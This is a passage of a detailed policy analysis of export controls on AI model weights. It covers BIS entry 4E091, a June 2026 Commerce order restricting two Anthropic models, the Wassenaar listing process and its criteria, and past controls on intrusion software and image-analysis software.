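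The reported testimony does not address the central legal question of whether answering a prompt is an export. Kessler's argument was about risk and speed. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier models, and cited President Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Asked what would bring the next developer forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary process is easier to run when the alternative is a letter like the one Anthropic received. Mayer Brown notes that another developer had already limited a launch to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, while Fable 5 was still offline.

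A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, might have settled the question. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in the federal district court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

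Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once it had access again. Legion's lawyer complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," though the government would dispute the part about evidence. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a decision on whether access is an export, so Commerce could make that claim again about another model, and a short order could again end before a judge rules on it.

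### A list entry compared with a letter

The United States has now tried both ways of controlling frontier models, though it never enforced the first.

| | 4E091 | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public, four months before compliance | Private, about 90 minutes before compliance |
| Developers | Anyone with a covered closed model | Anthropic |
| Activity | Transfers of weights | Transfers and remote use |
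| Foreign employees in the US | Mostly exempt | License required at first |
| Test | Training operations, with exemptions | The names of two models |
| End | A new rule, after 18 months | Further letters, after 18 days |

The 90-minute figure comes from *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Letters exist partly so that officials can act on short notice. If officials are right that a newly released model is dangerous, they can't wait four months for exporters to prepare. They can also lift a letter quickly. Lutnick lifted his in less than three weeks, while BIS took a year and a half to delete an entry it had already disowned.

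The order gave Anthropic too little time to comply precisely. With a few weeks' warning, it might have been able to verify its American customers and keep serving them. The shutdown also cut off people who used the models for defense. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News.

Entry 4E091 and the June letter differed in scope because they addressed different concerns. BIS wrote 4E091 to stop a foreign power from getting a permanent copy of a model, but allowed that power's citizens to use the model under the developer's supervision. Lutnick acted because he did not trust that supervision. A control on weights, however well drafted, does not prevent misuse through an API. If Commerce had only wanted to prevent the theft or sale of weights, it could have restricted transfers of the files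 without restricting access to the chatbot.

The list was more predictable, because a developer could calculate its training operations in advance and read the exemptions, even if some were hard to apply. Nobody could have worked out in May 2026 that Fable 5 would need a license in June. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Competitors therefore had to guess what distinguished Anthropic's. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policies were increasingly reaching companies through private letters instead of public rules that would apply to everyone. Kessler told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*,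 blamed the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies when officials find a problem.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. Every developer would then know the criteria, and BIS could act faster than it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS would have to describe the dangerous capability in terms that developers can test against, and the difficulty of doing that led it to count training operations in 2025.

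A foreign government could copy 4E091 almost word for word, because the entry describes a kind of item and names no company, as the supplier regimes' lists do. The June letter contains no definition or threshold to copy. Another state could send a similar letter if its law had a suitable catch-all control, but only to a developer within its reach, and most states have no frontier developer.

The letter also weakened the case for joint controls. In 2025, BIS had distinguished 18 allies from other countries, but Lutnick's order put a German bank and a Chinese army laboratory under the same license requirement. The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory." The think tank CEPA wrote that the episode had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. An American delegation proposing a common control on weights would now have to explain why the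 US removed its own in November and why allies should expect better treatment than they got in June. 4E091 would still be the best starting point for the proposal's text.

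## Whether model weights fit the supplier regimes' lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists already cover some AI models, although governments wrote the entries with other products in mind. The lists cover software and technology for weapons and certain dual-use goods, and a model trained for one of those items can count as either software or technology. A general-purpose model such as a chatbot usually falls outside the lists, so governments that want to control its weights routinely would need a new entry, such as one based on the text of 4E091.

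### What the lists already cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that a computer can execute. It defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use a product.

The lists cover software that an entry names directly and software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. They also cover technology "required" for a listed item, meaning only the technology "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance or functions.

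A French company that trained a model to recognize tanks from the air, for use in a military drone, would need a license to send the model to a customer abroad, because the drone is on the Munitions List and the model is software specially designed to operate it. If the French authorities treated the weights as technology instead, the company would probably still need a license, because the drone's ability to recognize tanks comes from the weights. Fine-tuning somebody else's general-purpose model wouldn't avoid the control, since the entry also covers software "modified" for the drone, although the original model would stay outside this entry.

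If an engineer at the same company uses a chatbot to write the drone's flight software, the chatbot fails both tests, however much time it saves. Nobody designed it for drones, and its weights are not peculiarly responsible for the drone's performance, because the engineer could have written the code with another model or with none.

Some munitions entries come closer to covering general-purpose models. One covers software specially designed or modified for "military offensive cyber operations". That would include a model that a contractor fine-tuned for an army's cyber unit, but not a general-purpose model that is good at breaking into networks. Another entry covers software "for determining the effects of" conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without the words "specially designed". Read literally, it might cover a chatbot that can estimate blast damage. But "for" suggests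 that the software must be intended for that use, and without that limit the entry would also cover ordinary spreadsheets.

The word "weights" appears on the dual-use list in the definition of a neural computer, a device whose hardware can change the weights of the connections between its components in response to earlier data. In an ordinary AI data center, software adjusts the weights and the chips do the arithmetic, so this entry is unlikely to cover either the chips or a file of model weights.

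In SIPRI's 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model is controlled. Training data is better evidence of purpose, because developers select and label it with a goal in mind. Many arms producers commission their own datasets, which makes the purpose of the resulting model easier to establish.

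Brockmann accepts that this method does not work for multi-purpose models that developers sell off the shelf, some of which end up in weapons. He thinks controlling all transfers of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Governments also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed". Wassenaar does not define the phrase and leaves it with its dictionary meaning, so two members could reach different conclusions about the same model.

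He proposes that states announce which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" or "specially designed". Any government could take these steps alone, and they would help exporters of military models, but they would not bring a chatbot's weights under control. He also suggests new Wassenaar or EU entries for sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make it easier to classify the models and data behind them.

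His remaining proposal, to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, could cover general-purpose models, though only for certain customers. The current common standard is narrow. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), members agreed in 2003 to require a license for unlisted dual-use items going to a destination under an arms embargo, if the authorities tell the exporter that the items may have a military end use. A broader version would let a government stop a sale of closed weights to a foreign army's supplier without listing weights, but only if the government heard about the sale in time.

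### Software, technology or neither

BIS described AI models as software in the AI Diffusion Rule but listed their weights as technology. The two classifications can be partly reconciled because the weights are only part of the model. In the earlier example of a model that predicts rents, the program multiplies the floor area by one number and adds another. The weights file contains only those two numbers, say 20 and 300, and no instructions, so it is not a program under Wassenaar's definition.

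A government that wanted to classify weights as software could point out that the definition includes instructions "convertible into" a form that a computer can execute. A developer can write weights into code, even a trillion of them, and the result is clearly a sequence of instructions, such as "multiply the area by 20, then add 300". But this requires the model's architecture, which the weights file alone does not supply. If an entry covered only weights and code together, an exporter could send them separately.

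The "technology" category fits a weights file better in one respect, because Wassenaar's examples of technical data include formulae, tables and models, and a weights file is essentially a very long table. SIPRI agrees that technical data could conceivably include trained models. But technology has to be information for developing, producing or using a product, and the obvious product here is the AI model itself. Weights are most of that model rather than instructions for using it. Since the lists do not cover general-purpose models as products, there is no listed product for which the weights could be "required". BIS got around this by naming the weights directly in the entry.

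Weights also fit Wassenaar's lesser-known term "library" quite well. Wassenaar defines a library as a collection of technical information that may improve a system's performance when the system refers to it, and a program that runs an AI model refers to the weights at every step. However, the Munitions List covers only libraries specially designed or modified for military use with listed systems, so it could cover the tank-recognition weights but not a chatbot's.

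Whether weights count as software or technology matters because different exemptions apply. Wassenaar exempts most software that anyone can buy from stock, including online, and install without much help from the supplier. A developer who sold copies of its weights to any buyer could try to use this exemption, even if buyers had to promise not to share the file. Technology has no such exemption, but it has one for basic scientific research, which a university might invoke for a model trained mainly to learn about fundamental principles. The classification also matters under American law, where the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

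| Situation | Weights as software | Weights as technology |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on public sale, no sharing allowed | Possibly exempt | Covered |
| Weights produced in basic research | Covered | Possibly exempt |
| Foreign employee opens the file in the US | Probably not a deemed export | Deemed export |
| Published weights | Exempt | Exempt |

The table is based on the assumptions that an entry covers the weights and that a US regulator would treat them, if they were software, as closer to object code than to source code. Members could remove the retail exemption for weights, as they have for information security software.

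Wassenaar's members would not all have to classify weights the same way. They agreed that a state could control source code as software alone or as both software and technology, depending on national practice, and they could adopt a similar understanding for weights. The exemptions would then vary by country unless the entry spelled them out, so it is probably better to define "model weights" as a separate term and write the exemptions into the entry, as BIS did. The entry would still have to go under one of the list's headings, but the choice of heading would matter less.

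### From national proposal to national law

Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, describes how an item gets onto Wassenaar's lists. A company or a ministry may have the idea, but only a member state can propose it. The proposal has thirteen sections, including the new text, a technical justification and an assessment against the regime's selection criteria. If the United States proposed an entry for weights in 2027 and the regime still kept to the calendar that Evans describes, the process would look like this:

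1. In early March, the United States uploads the proposal to a secure system, and other members work out their positions.
2. In June, the Expert Group meets for two weeks. It sorts the year's proposals, usually about 60, and forms technical working groups for the harder ones. Members can make counter-proposals. A poll at the end records where each state stands.
3. Over the summer, members negotiate informally over the parameters, such as the number of training operations.
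4. In the autumn, the Expert Group meets again. If every member agrees, it sends the text to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members. Otherwise it drops the proposal or carries it over to the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can stay on the table for only three years before its sponsor has to withdraw and rewrite it.
5. In December, the plenary adopts the entry. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes its decisions by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop it.
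6. In 2028, members put the entry into national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page warns that the date may vary from state to state.

Evans found that the last step could be immediate in countries that use the Wassenaar lists directly and could take almost a year in others. The European Union is among the slower adopters. On November 15, 2025, its list was updated to include the regimes' 2024 decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission announced the update for the 2025 decisions in mid-September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

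An American proposal from March 2027 might therefore become EU law in November 2028 if nobody objected. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, they would by then be about 13 times larger than when the United States chose the threshold. If the proposal needed the full three years, the entry would take effect in November 2030, and the multiple would be about 270.

In the 1990s, Wassenaar's limits on computer performance risked being out of date by the time they applied. Evans recounts that a change took about two years to get from proposal to national law, and computers were likely to double in performance in that time. Members didn't want to obstruct ordinary trade, so they had to guess how fast commercial computers would be when the limit took effect. Guessing the size of training runs would be harder because they grow much faster.

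An expiry date could keep a threshold from staying in force after it stops being useful. The Wassenaar list of 2022 had one for an aerospace technology entry, which was valid until the end of 2024 unless members unanimously renewed it. But an expiry date would also let a single member end the control by refusing to renew it. Alternatively, members could copy the moving threshold in Note 2 of 4E091, which rose with the best published model and would not need a new decision each year. Each government would then have to estimate the threshold, and the 42 could easily reach different estimates.

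#### The American duty to propose

US law can require the government to start this process. Section 4817(c) of title 50, part of ECRA, directs the Secretary of State, after consulting the Commerce and Defense departments, to propose to the relevant regimes any technology that the government has identified as emerging or foundational under that section. If a regime has not added the technology three years after the proposal, the head of the responsible department may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control. The three-year period matches Wassenaar's unwritten limit.

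The duty depends on a formal identification, which involves several departments. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited another part of section 4817 when he restricted the two Claude models in June 2026. If he had properly identified their technology under the section, the State Department should have proposed it to a regime. But his under secretary, Kessler, said the letter had not gone through interagency review. Commerce has also lifted those restrictions and removed 4E091, so it would be odd for American diplomats to ask other countries for a control that the United States no longer has.

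The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but nothing on AI models. A state could still have proposed controls on model weights without the public knowing, because Wassenaar keeps proposals on its secure system and restricts its working groups' reports. The chair scheduled the next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna.

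### Testing weights against Wassenaar's criteria

A proposal also has to show that the item belongs on the list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's criteria date from 1994, when governments were still negotiating the regime's creation. A dual-use item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities, which a footnote ties to the Munitions List. Members also weigh whether the item is available outside the regime, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. An item does not have to do well on all four of these factors.

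#### Military significance

The best argument that model weights have military significance is probably their potential use in cyber operations. Software for military offensive cyber operations is on the Munitions List, and a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a network could help an army write and use such software. The model's general usefulness does not rule out listing it, because Wassenaar also lists fast computers, which have many civilian uses.

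However, nearly everything that makes an army more productive enhances its capabilities to some extent, including accounting software, which governments do not list. The criterion covers only key elements, so a government proposing to list frontier weights would need evidence that possessing them makes a large difference to a particular listed capability. BIS did not provide that evidence in 2025. It controlled 4E091 for regional stability instead of national security, and one of its main examples of misuse, biological weapons, falls under the Australia Group. Evidence on cyber capabilities could meet the criterion, but it would support listing models that are good at cyberattacks more readily than listing every model trained with more than a set number of operations.

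#### Availability outside the members

China is not a member of Wassenaar, and its developers publish the strongest open-weight models. The best closed models are still four to seven months ahead, so when one comes out, a buyer in a non-member country cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Supporters of listing can cite this lead, but even an uncontested entry might need 20 months to become EU law. A model that no Chinese developer could match when the United States wrote its proposal would probably have a downloadable rival before the control began.

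This is the hardest criterion for a fixed threshold to meet. A moving threshold like the one in Note 2 does much better because it exempts a closed model once published models have caught up. But it would need a better measure of capability than Note 2's count of operations.

Foreign availability would matter after listing too. Evans notes that proposals to loosen a control usually rest on the claim that the item no longer meets one of the criteria, and gives satellites as a likely example. Companies that wanted to sell weights abroad could make the same argument every time a Chinese developer published a stronger model. But removing an entry also takes consensus, so a single government could keep an outdated control in place.

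#### Effective control

Few companies can train a frontier model, and they have commercial reasons to guard the weights. A licensing agency would have to watch perhaps a dozen developers and their hosting partners, compared with thousands of companies for a common machine part. The criterion also cannot require goods that a customs officer can see, since Wassenaar members already agree that national laws should cover electronic transfers of listed software and technology.

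The opposing argument is that one leaked copy of a model can supply everyone, so controls on weights can't withstand the limited smuggling that controls on machine parts can. Computers are again a precedent. According to Evans, once people could link ordinary machines around the world into a supercomputer, the idea that governments could control the hardware was "all but dead". Members kept a limit on single purchases of large systems and turned their attention to the software that connects computers.

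Governments could back up controls on weights with controls on hardware, because anyone who obtains a large model still needs many advanced chips to serve it to large numbers of users. A listing could probably control what honest developers do with closed weights. It would do little about theft, but members accept this limit for every design file on the list.

#### A clear and objective specification

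A threshold in training operations is a number, so it is more precise than a term like "dangerous AI". It would also be easier to apply than Wassenaar's first measure of computer performance, inherited from CoCom, because AI developers would already know their figure. Evans describes the Wassenaar measure as made up for the purpose of control. No company used it, so manufacturers had to take new measurements to find out whether they needed a license.

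Adjusted peak performance, the measure that Wassenaar adopted later, illustrates both a good specification and how one can go wrong. An exporter multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, a type built for calculations on long rows of numbers, and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds up the results. The 2022 list set the limit for a computer at 70 trillion weighted operations per second. A computer with a hundred vector processors, each running at one trillion operations per second, scores 90 trillion and exceeds the limit, while one with a hundred ordinary processors of the same speed scores 30 trillion.

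Anyone with the data sheet can check this, but the measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and AI chips mostly use shorter ones. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it trains a model. Other entries can cover such chips, but the example shows that a clear specification can still miss the capability that matters.

As a measure of capability, training operations have the same weakness, and a licensing officer can check them only against the developer's logs. A good entry would therefore need counting rules at least as detailed as BIS's and a record-keeping requirement. With those, it could meet the criterion about as well as the computer entry did. A direct test of capability would track the danger better but would be less objective, unless members agreed on who runs the test and how.

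### Narrower entries in the other regimes

Under Wassenaar's criteria, an item should not normally qualify for listing if another regime already controls it, unless Wassenaar has different concerns. This raises the question of whether the other regimes should act first. They cover narrower subjects, and the models they might list are also narrower.

The Australia Group could list biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. These models are more closely connected to a particular weapon than chatbots are, and far fewer companies trade in them. According to Evans, the group set up an expert body on synthetic biology in 2008 and later extended the work to other emerging technologies. As of 2014, it had no standard form for proposals and considered about a dozen a year at most, so willing members would face fewer formalities than in Wassenaar, though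 a change still took at least a year.

The threshold in 4E091 would miss biological models because they are much smaller than frontier language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the figure in 4E091. But a low threshold would also cover many harmless models, such as one that designs enzymes for detergent.

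Training data might be a better criterion. The Australia Group already lists dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins by name, so an entry could cover unpublished weights trained on more than a stated amount of data about those agents. This would apply Brockmann's idea that data indicates a model's purpose, and developers could use their own records to check whether a model was covered. However, an exporter could avoid the control by supplying a model trained without the dangerous data and letting the customer fine-tune it. Preventing this would require controlling the data as well, and much of it is probably public.

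The group's past practice also makes an early listing less likely. Evans explains that the group's chemical lists concentrate on substances that weapons programs have sought or used. The lists contained 63 precursors when about 75 million chemical substances were known. By that standard, members would want evidence that a weapons program had tried to get a biological design model before they listed one. Countries outside the group already object that it controls chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not list, and a control on tools for designing medicines would strengthen that objection.

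The nuclear and missile regimes have less need for a new entry. The Missile Technology Control Regime lists software and technology alongside rockets and drones. A model trained to guide a rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers would probably count as software for a listed system, like the tank-recognition model under Wassenaar. A proposal to the Nuclear Suppliers Group must state the item's non-nuclear uses and the effect on non-nuclear trade. Listing a model trained to simulate uranium enrichment would have little effect on that trade, while listing a chatbot would affect almost all of the chatbot's business. The group is also slow to change its lists. Its first fundamental review lasted from 2010 to 2013 and approved 54 of about 120 proposals.

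Weapon-specific models are also likely to come from governments and their contractors, who seldom offer them for sale. A new entry would add little to the existing controls on software and technology beyond making clear that they apply to AI, which governments could do more easily with guidance. The US government wrote the missile regime's public handbook, which explains what the listed items are, what they look like and what else people use them for. It could add a page on trained models without proposing a change to the list.

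## Earlier efforts to list software: intrusion tools and image analysis

Wassenaar's members have listed software by function before. In December 2013 they added tools for breaking into computers, then took four years to correct the text. The United States has also tried to get Wassenaar to adopt its control on software for training neural networks to analyze satellite images. It imposed that control alone in January 2020, and the control appears to have expired three years later without Wassenaar adopting it.

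### What the 2013 entry covered

Britain proposed the entry on intrusion software. It wanted to control "Advanced Persistent Threat Software", malware that lets a government take over a device and extract its data, according to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013). The plenary of December 3–4 also listed equipment for monitoring internet traffic. WTTL (2013), a trade newsletter, said the surveillance controls came from European members who had discovered that European firms supplied monitoring systems to the Libyan leader Muammar Gadhafi.

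The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the agreed definition of intrusion software. Such software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. Debuggers and a few other common tools are exempt.

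The entry listed the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. If an Italian company sells spyware to a foreign police force, the program hidden on a suspect's phone is the intrusion software, but the listed item is the server from which the police install the program and send it commands. One advantage of this design is that a traveler with an infected phone does not export anything on the list.

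### Why security researchers objected

The part of the entry on technology caused the most trouble. To show that a security flaw is serious, a researcher often has to work out how an attacker could get past the device's protections and run instructions on it. A written explanation of this also counts as technology for developing intrusion software. BIS confirmed this in May 2015, when it proposed a rule to bring the entry into US law. It wrote that the technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It said the entry also covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points.

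Suppose a researcher in San Francisco finds a flaw in a router made in Munich and privately sends the manufacturer an explanation of how to exploit it. Under BIS's proposal, the researcher would have needed a license, as for every destination except Canada. Showing the explanation to an Indian colleague in the San Francisco office would also have required a license, as a deemed export. Posting it on a public website would not have, since published technology is outside the EAR, but criminals could then have used the flaw before the manufacturer fixed it. 4E091 also treated publication more leniently than private sharing.

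The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to look favorably on some license applications, including those to send items to US companies' subsidiaries and commercial partners in friendly countries. But it would apply a presumption of denial to items with "zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet had a chance to fix, so the strictest policy could have applied to the flaw reports that manufacturers most needed.

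BIS admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments, which it summarized in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters thought that the entries were too broad and described the intended items inaccurately. Others objected to the licensing burden on work that improves security, or warned that the control on technology could cripple research. Even Privacy International, a campaign group that had welcomed the Wassenaar controls, found in its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the text lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

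### The 2017 revision

The United States went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the entry, although BIS could have written exceptions into the US rule instead. The European Union had already adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015), so exceptions in US law alone would have left European researchers under the broad text.

The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the control on equipment and software by adding the words "command and control", to focus it on tools that people can use maliciously. They exempted products that only provide basic software updates. Most importantly for researchers, they exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it) or cyber incident response (dealing with an attack). Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance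 Tools*, credited the United States with negotiating the exceptions for research.

The table assumes that the information in each case is detailed enough to count as technology for developing intrusion software.

| Case | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a control server for spyware | Covered | Covered |
| A researcher privately tells a manufacturer how to exploit a flaw in its product | Covered | Exempt |
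| A bank explains an attack to the team responding to it | Covered | Exempt |
| Two researchers privately exchange a method of attack, with no flaw to fix | Covered | Probably covered |
| A researcher posts the method on a public website | Exempt | Exempt |

When BIS finally put the entry into US law, researchers still objected to the fourth case because they often share information unrelated to fixing a particular flaw (Federal Register, 2022). BIS replied that much of what they had in mind, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming vulnerable products, was not controlled. It promised guidance but did not change the text. BIS received only 12 comments this time, which suggests that the 2017 changes had resolved most of the objections.

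The American control took effect on March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the plenary that created the entry. For most of that time, American companies faced different export rules from their European competitors, although BIS already controlled many of the same products because they contained encryption.

### Licensing and the spyware trade

BIS paired the new control with a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exception allows exports to most destinations without a license, but not to most government buyers in countries that raise security or proliferation concerns, or to many private buyers in a smaller group of countries that includes China. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

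That last condition probably comes closer to Britain's original target than the definition of intrusion software does. A company testing its own network and a police force spying on a suspect may use similar tools, but only the company has the network owner's permission.

BIS estimated how many licenses exporters would need. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments, worth $39.1 million, under existing list entries that the rule affected. Of these, 120 shipments worth $1.9 million went to countries where ACE would not have covered them. BIS had no shipping data for the new intrusion software entries, so it extrapolated from general statistics on computer and telecommunications exports and estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year could use ACE. These forecasts suggest a modest burden on exporters, but they do not measure how many sales BIS approved or refused, or whether spyware companies lost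 business.

The entry could only have a limited effect on the trade, because it requires exporters to get a license but does not require governments to refuse one. A government that wants a foreign police force to have spyware can approve the sale. But the entry's influence extends beyond Wassenaar's members. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that Israel, which is not a member, refers in its export law to the relevant Wassenaar list "as periodically updated".

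### Image analysis software under 0D521

On January 6, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an AI item to the temporary 0Y521 series, numbering it 0D521 because it was software. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) describes software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, to analyze geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of points in space that map a surface).

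The software had to do four things. For example, it had to let an analyst looking for trucks in satellite images mark some trucks and some other objects through a graphical interface. It then had to adjust the pictures of trucks to a common scale, color and rotation, train the network to tell trucks from the other objects, and use the trained network to find trucks in the imagery by matching their rotational patterns.

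Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada, and the only license exception covered exports by or to the US government. The law firm Akin Gump (2020) suggested that machine learning experts send BIS comments on whether similar software was available abroad.

A control in this series lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the item to the relevant regime. Any further extension requires the under secretary who runs BIS to determine that it is in the national interest. The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the regime did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. BIS extended the control to January 2022 in its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Members met in 2021 but lacked time to discuss the proposal, so BIS granted the second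 extension, to January 6, 2023, in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

The control seems to have ended on January 6, 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which lists the items in the series, gives that as the day the software would fall into the residual class EAR99 unless BIS moved it to another entry or renewed the control. BIS has to publish any renewal, and a June 2026 copy of the table, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, includes no amendment after January 2022. The table still contains the software's entry, but this is weak evidence of a renewal, since it also contains the entry for an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016. Wassenaar probably never adopted the proposal, since BIS would then have been expected to give the software a permanent entry.

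It is hard to tell whether members disliked the proposal or ran out of time. The temporary control lasted three years, a period that included three annual plenaries, and the pandemic disrupted two of them. If members had agreed in December 2022, BIS would have had only about a month to write a permanent entry before the temporary one expired.

### What the precedents suggest for weights

Mayer Brown's proposal to control AI models through the 0Y521 series would put them on the same schedule. If BIS listed weights there in January 2027, it could keep the control beyond January 2028 only if the United States had made a proposal to a regime. Unless the under secretary intervened, the control would end by January 2030, after three more plenaries. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, they would be about 97 times larger by then than when BIS chose its threshold. The United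 States might have to revise its proposal while other members were still considering it.

4E091 was an ordinary entry with no expiry date, so BIS could have kept it for years without persuading any ally. Evans notes that a government can change its national list in days. But until a multilateral regime adopts the same control, only companies within reach of US law need a license, and buyers can turn to suppliers elsewhere. The United States accepted this for image analysis software for three years and then apparently gave up the control.

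Both precedents also show how hard it is to define software by function. The members defined intrusion software so broadly that the definition covered people who fix flaws as well as those who exploit them. BIS defined image analysis software so narrowly that a product without a graphical interface would not have been covered. The entry also applied to the software that trains a network, so a company that sold only the trained weights would have been outside it. A count of training operations partly avoids both problems, because a developer cannot escape it by removing a feature and it does not depend on the model's purpose.

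Listing models that are good at cyberattacks would bring back the problem of 2013, since the same models help defenders find flaws. Exempting exports by purpose, as members did in 2017, would not work as well for model weights. Members could safely exempt a report to a manufacturer about one flaw because it has a fairly narrow use, but a company that receives weights for defensive testing can also use them for attacks. It would make more sense to exempt trusted recipients, such as government institutes that test models for safety, provided they store the weights securely.

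BIS did not ask the public about the intrusion software entry until seventeen months after Wassenaar had adopted it, when any correction needed the agreement of every member. If a mistake in an entry on weights took four years to correct, the largest training runs would grow roughly 450-fold in that time. A government could reduce the risk of such a mistake by publishing its draft entry before proposing it. BIS already has comments on 4E091, but most of them concern chips and offer little help with the wording.

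An overbroad entry would probably harm trade in closed weights less than the intrusion software entry harmed security research. One person can find a software flaw, and researchers routinely share information about flaws across borders. There are few frontier developers, and they have little reason to send their weights to outsiders, so licensing officers could deal with each developer individually until larger training runs brought many more models above a fixed threshold.

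Because training is expensive, a unilateral control on weights also has more force than 0D521 had. A small team at a foreign software company could write its own image analysis tool, but a foreign AI developer needs a large stock of advanced chips to match a frontier model. That advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken less time than adding an item to the Wassenaar list.

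## Which governments would have to agree

All 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, would have to accept an entry on model weights. China is not a member, so it would have no vote and its companies would have no duty to follow the entry. A smaller group of governments could act without either country, as several have done with quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. But most frontier closed weights belong to American companies, and the United States removed its own control in November 2026.

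### Who sits in which regime

Wassenaar still had 42 members in August 2026, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Türkiye, Russia and every European Union member except Cyprus. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Israel, Singapore and Taiwan are not members but have adopted similar controls.

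| Regime | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member | Member | Applied, not admitted |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Member | Member | Member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Member | Member | Applied, not admitted |
| Australia Group | Member | Not a member | Applied, not admitted |

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three regimes. The applications stalled because members worried about China's proliferation record, and SIPRI adds that China then lost interest.

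The Australia Group is the only multilateral export control regime with neither Russia nor China as a member, so neither country could veto an entry on its control lists for biological design models. At its plenary in Paris in June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) listed emerging technology among the subjects its members discuss.

### What Wassenaar can still agree on

Wassenaar's members continue to update their lists. In December 2024 they added sub-orbital spacecraft to the Munitions List and technology for making certain metal powders, used in advanced 3D printing, to the dual-use list, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). In December 2025 they made smaller changes, revising the entries on lasers, cameras and other goods and removing some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that they no longer consider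 militarily significant. The 2026 plenary is due in Vienna in December, and no results were public by December 5.

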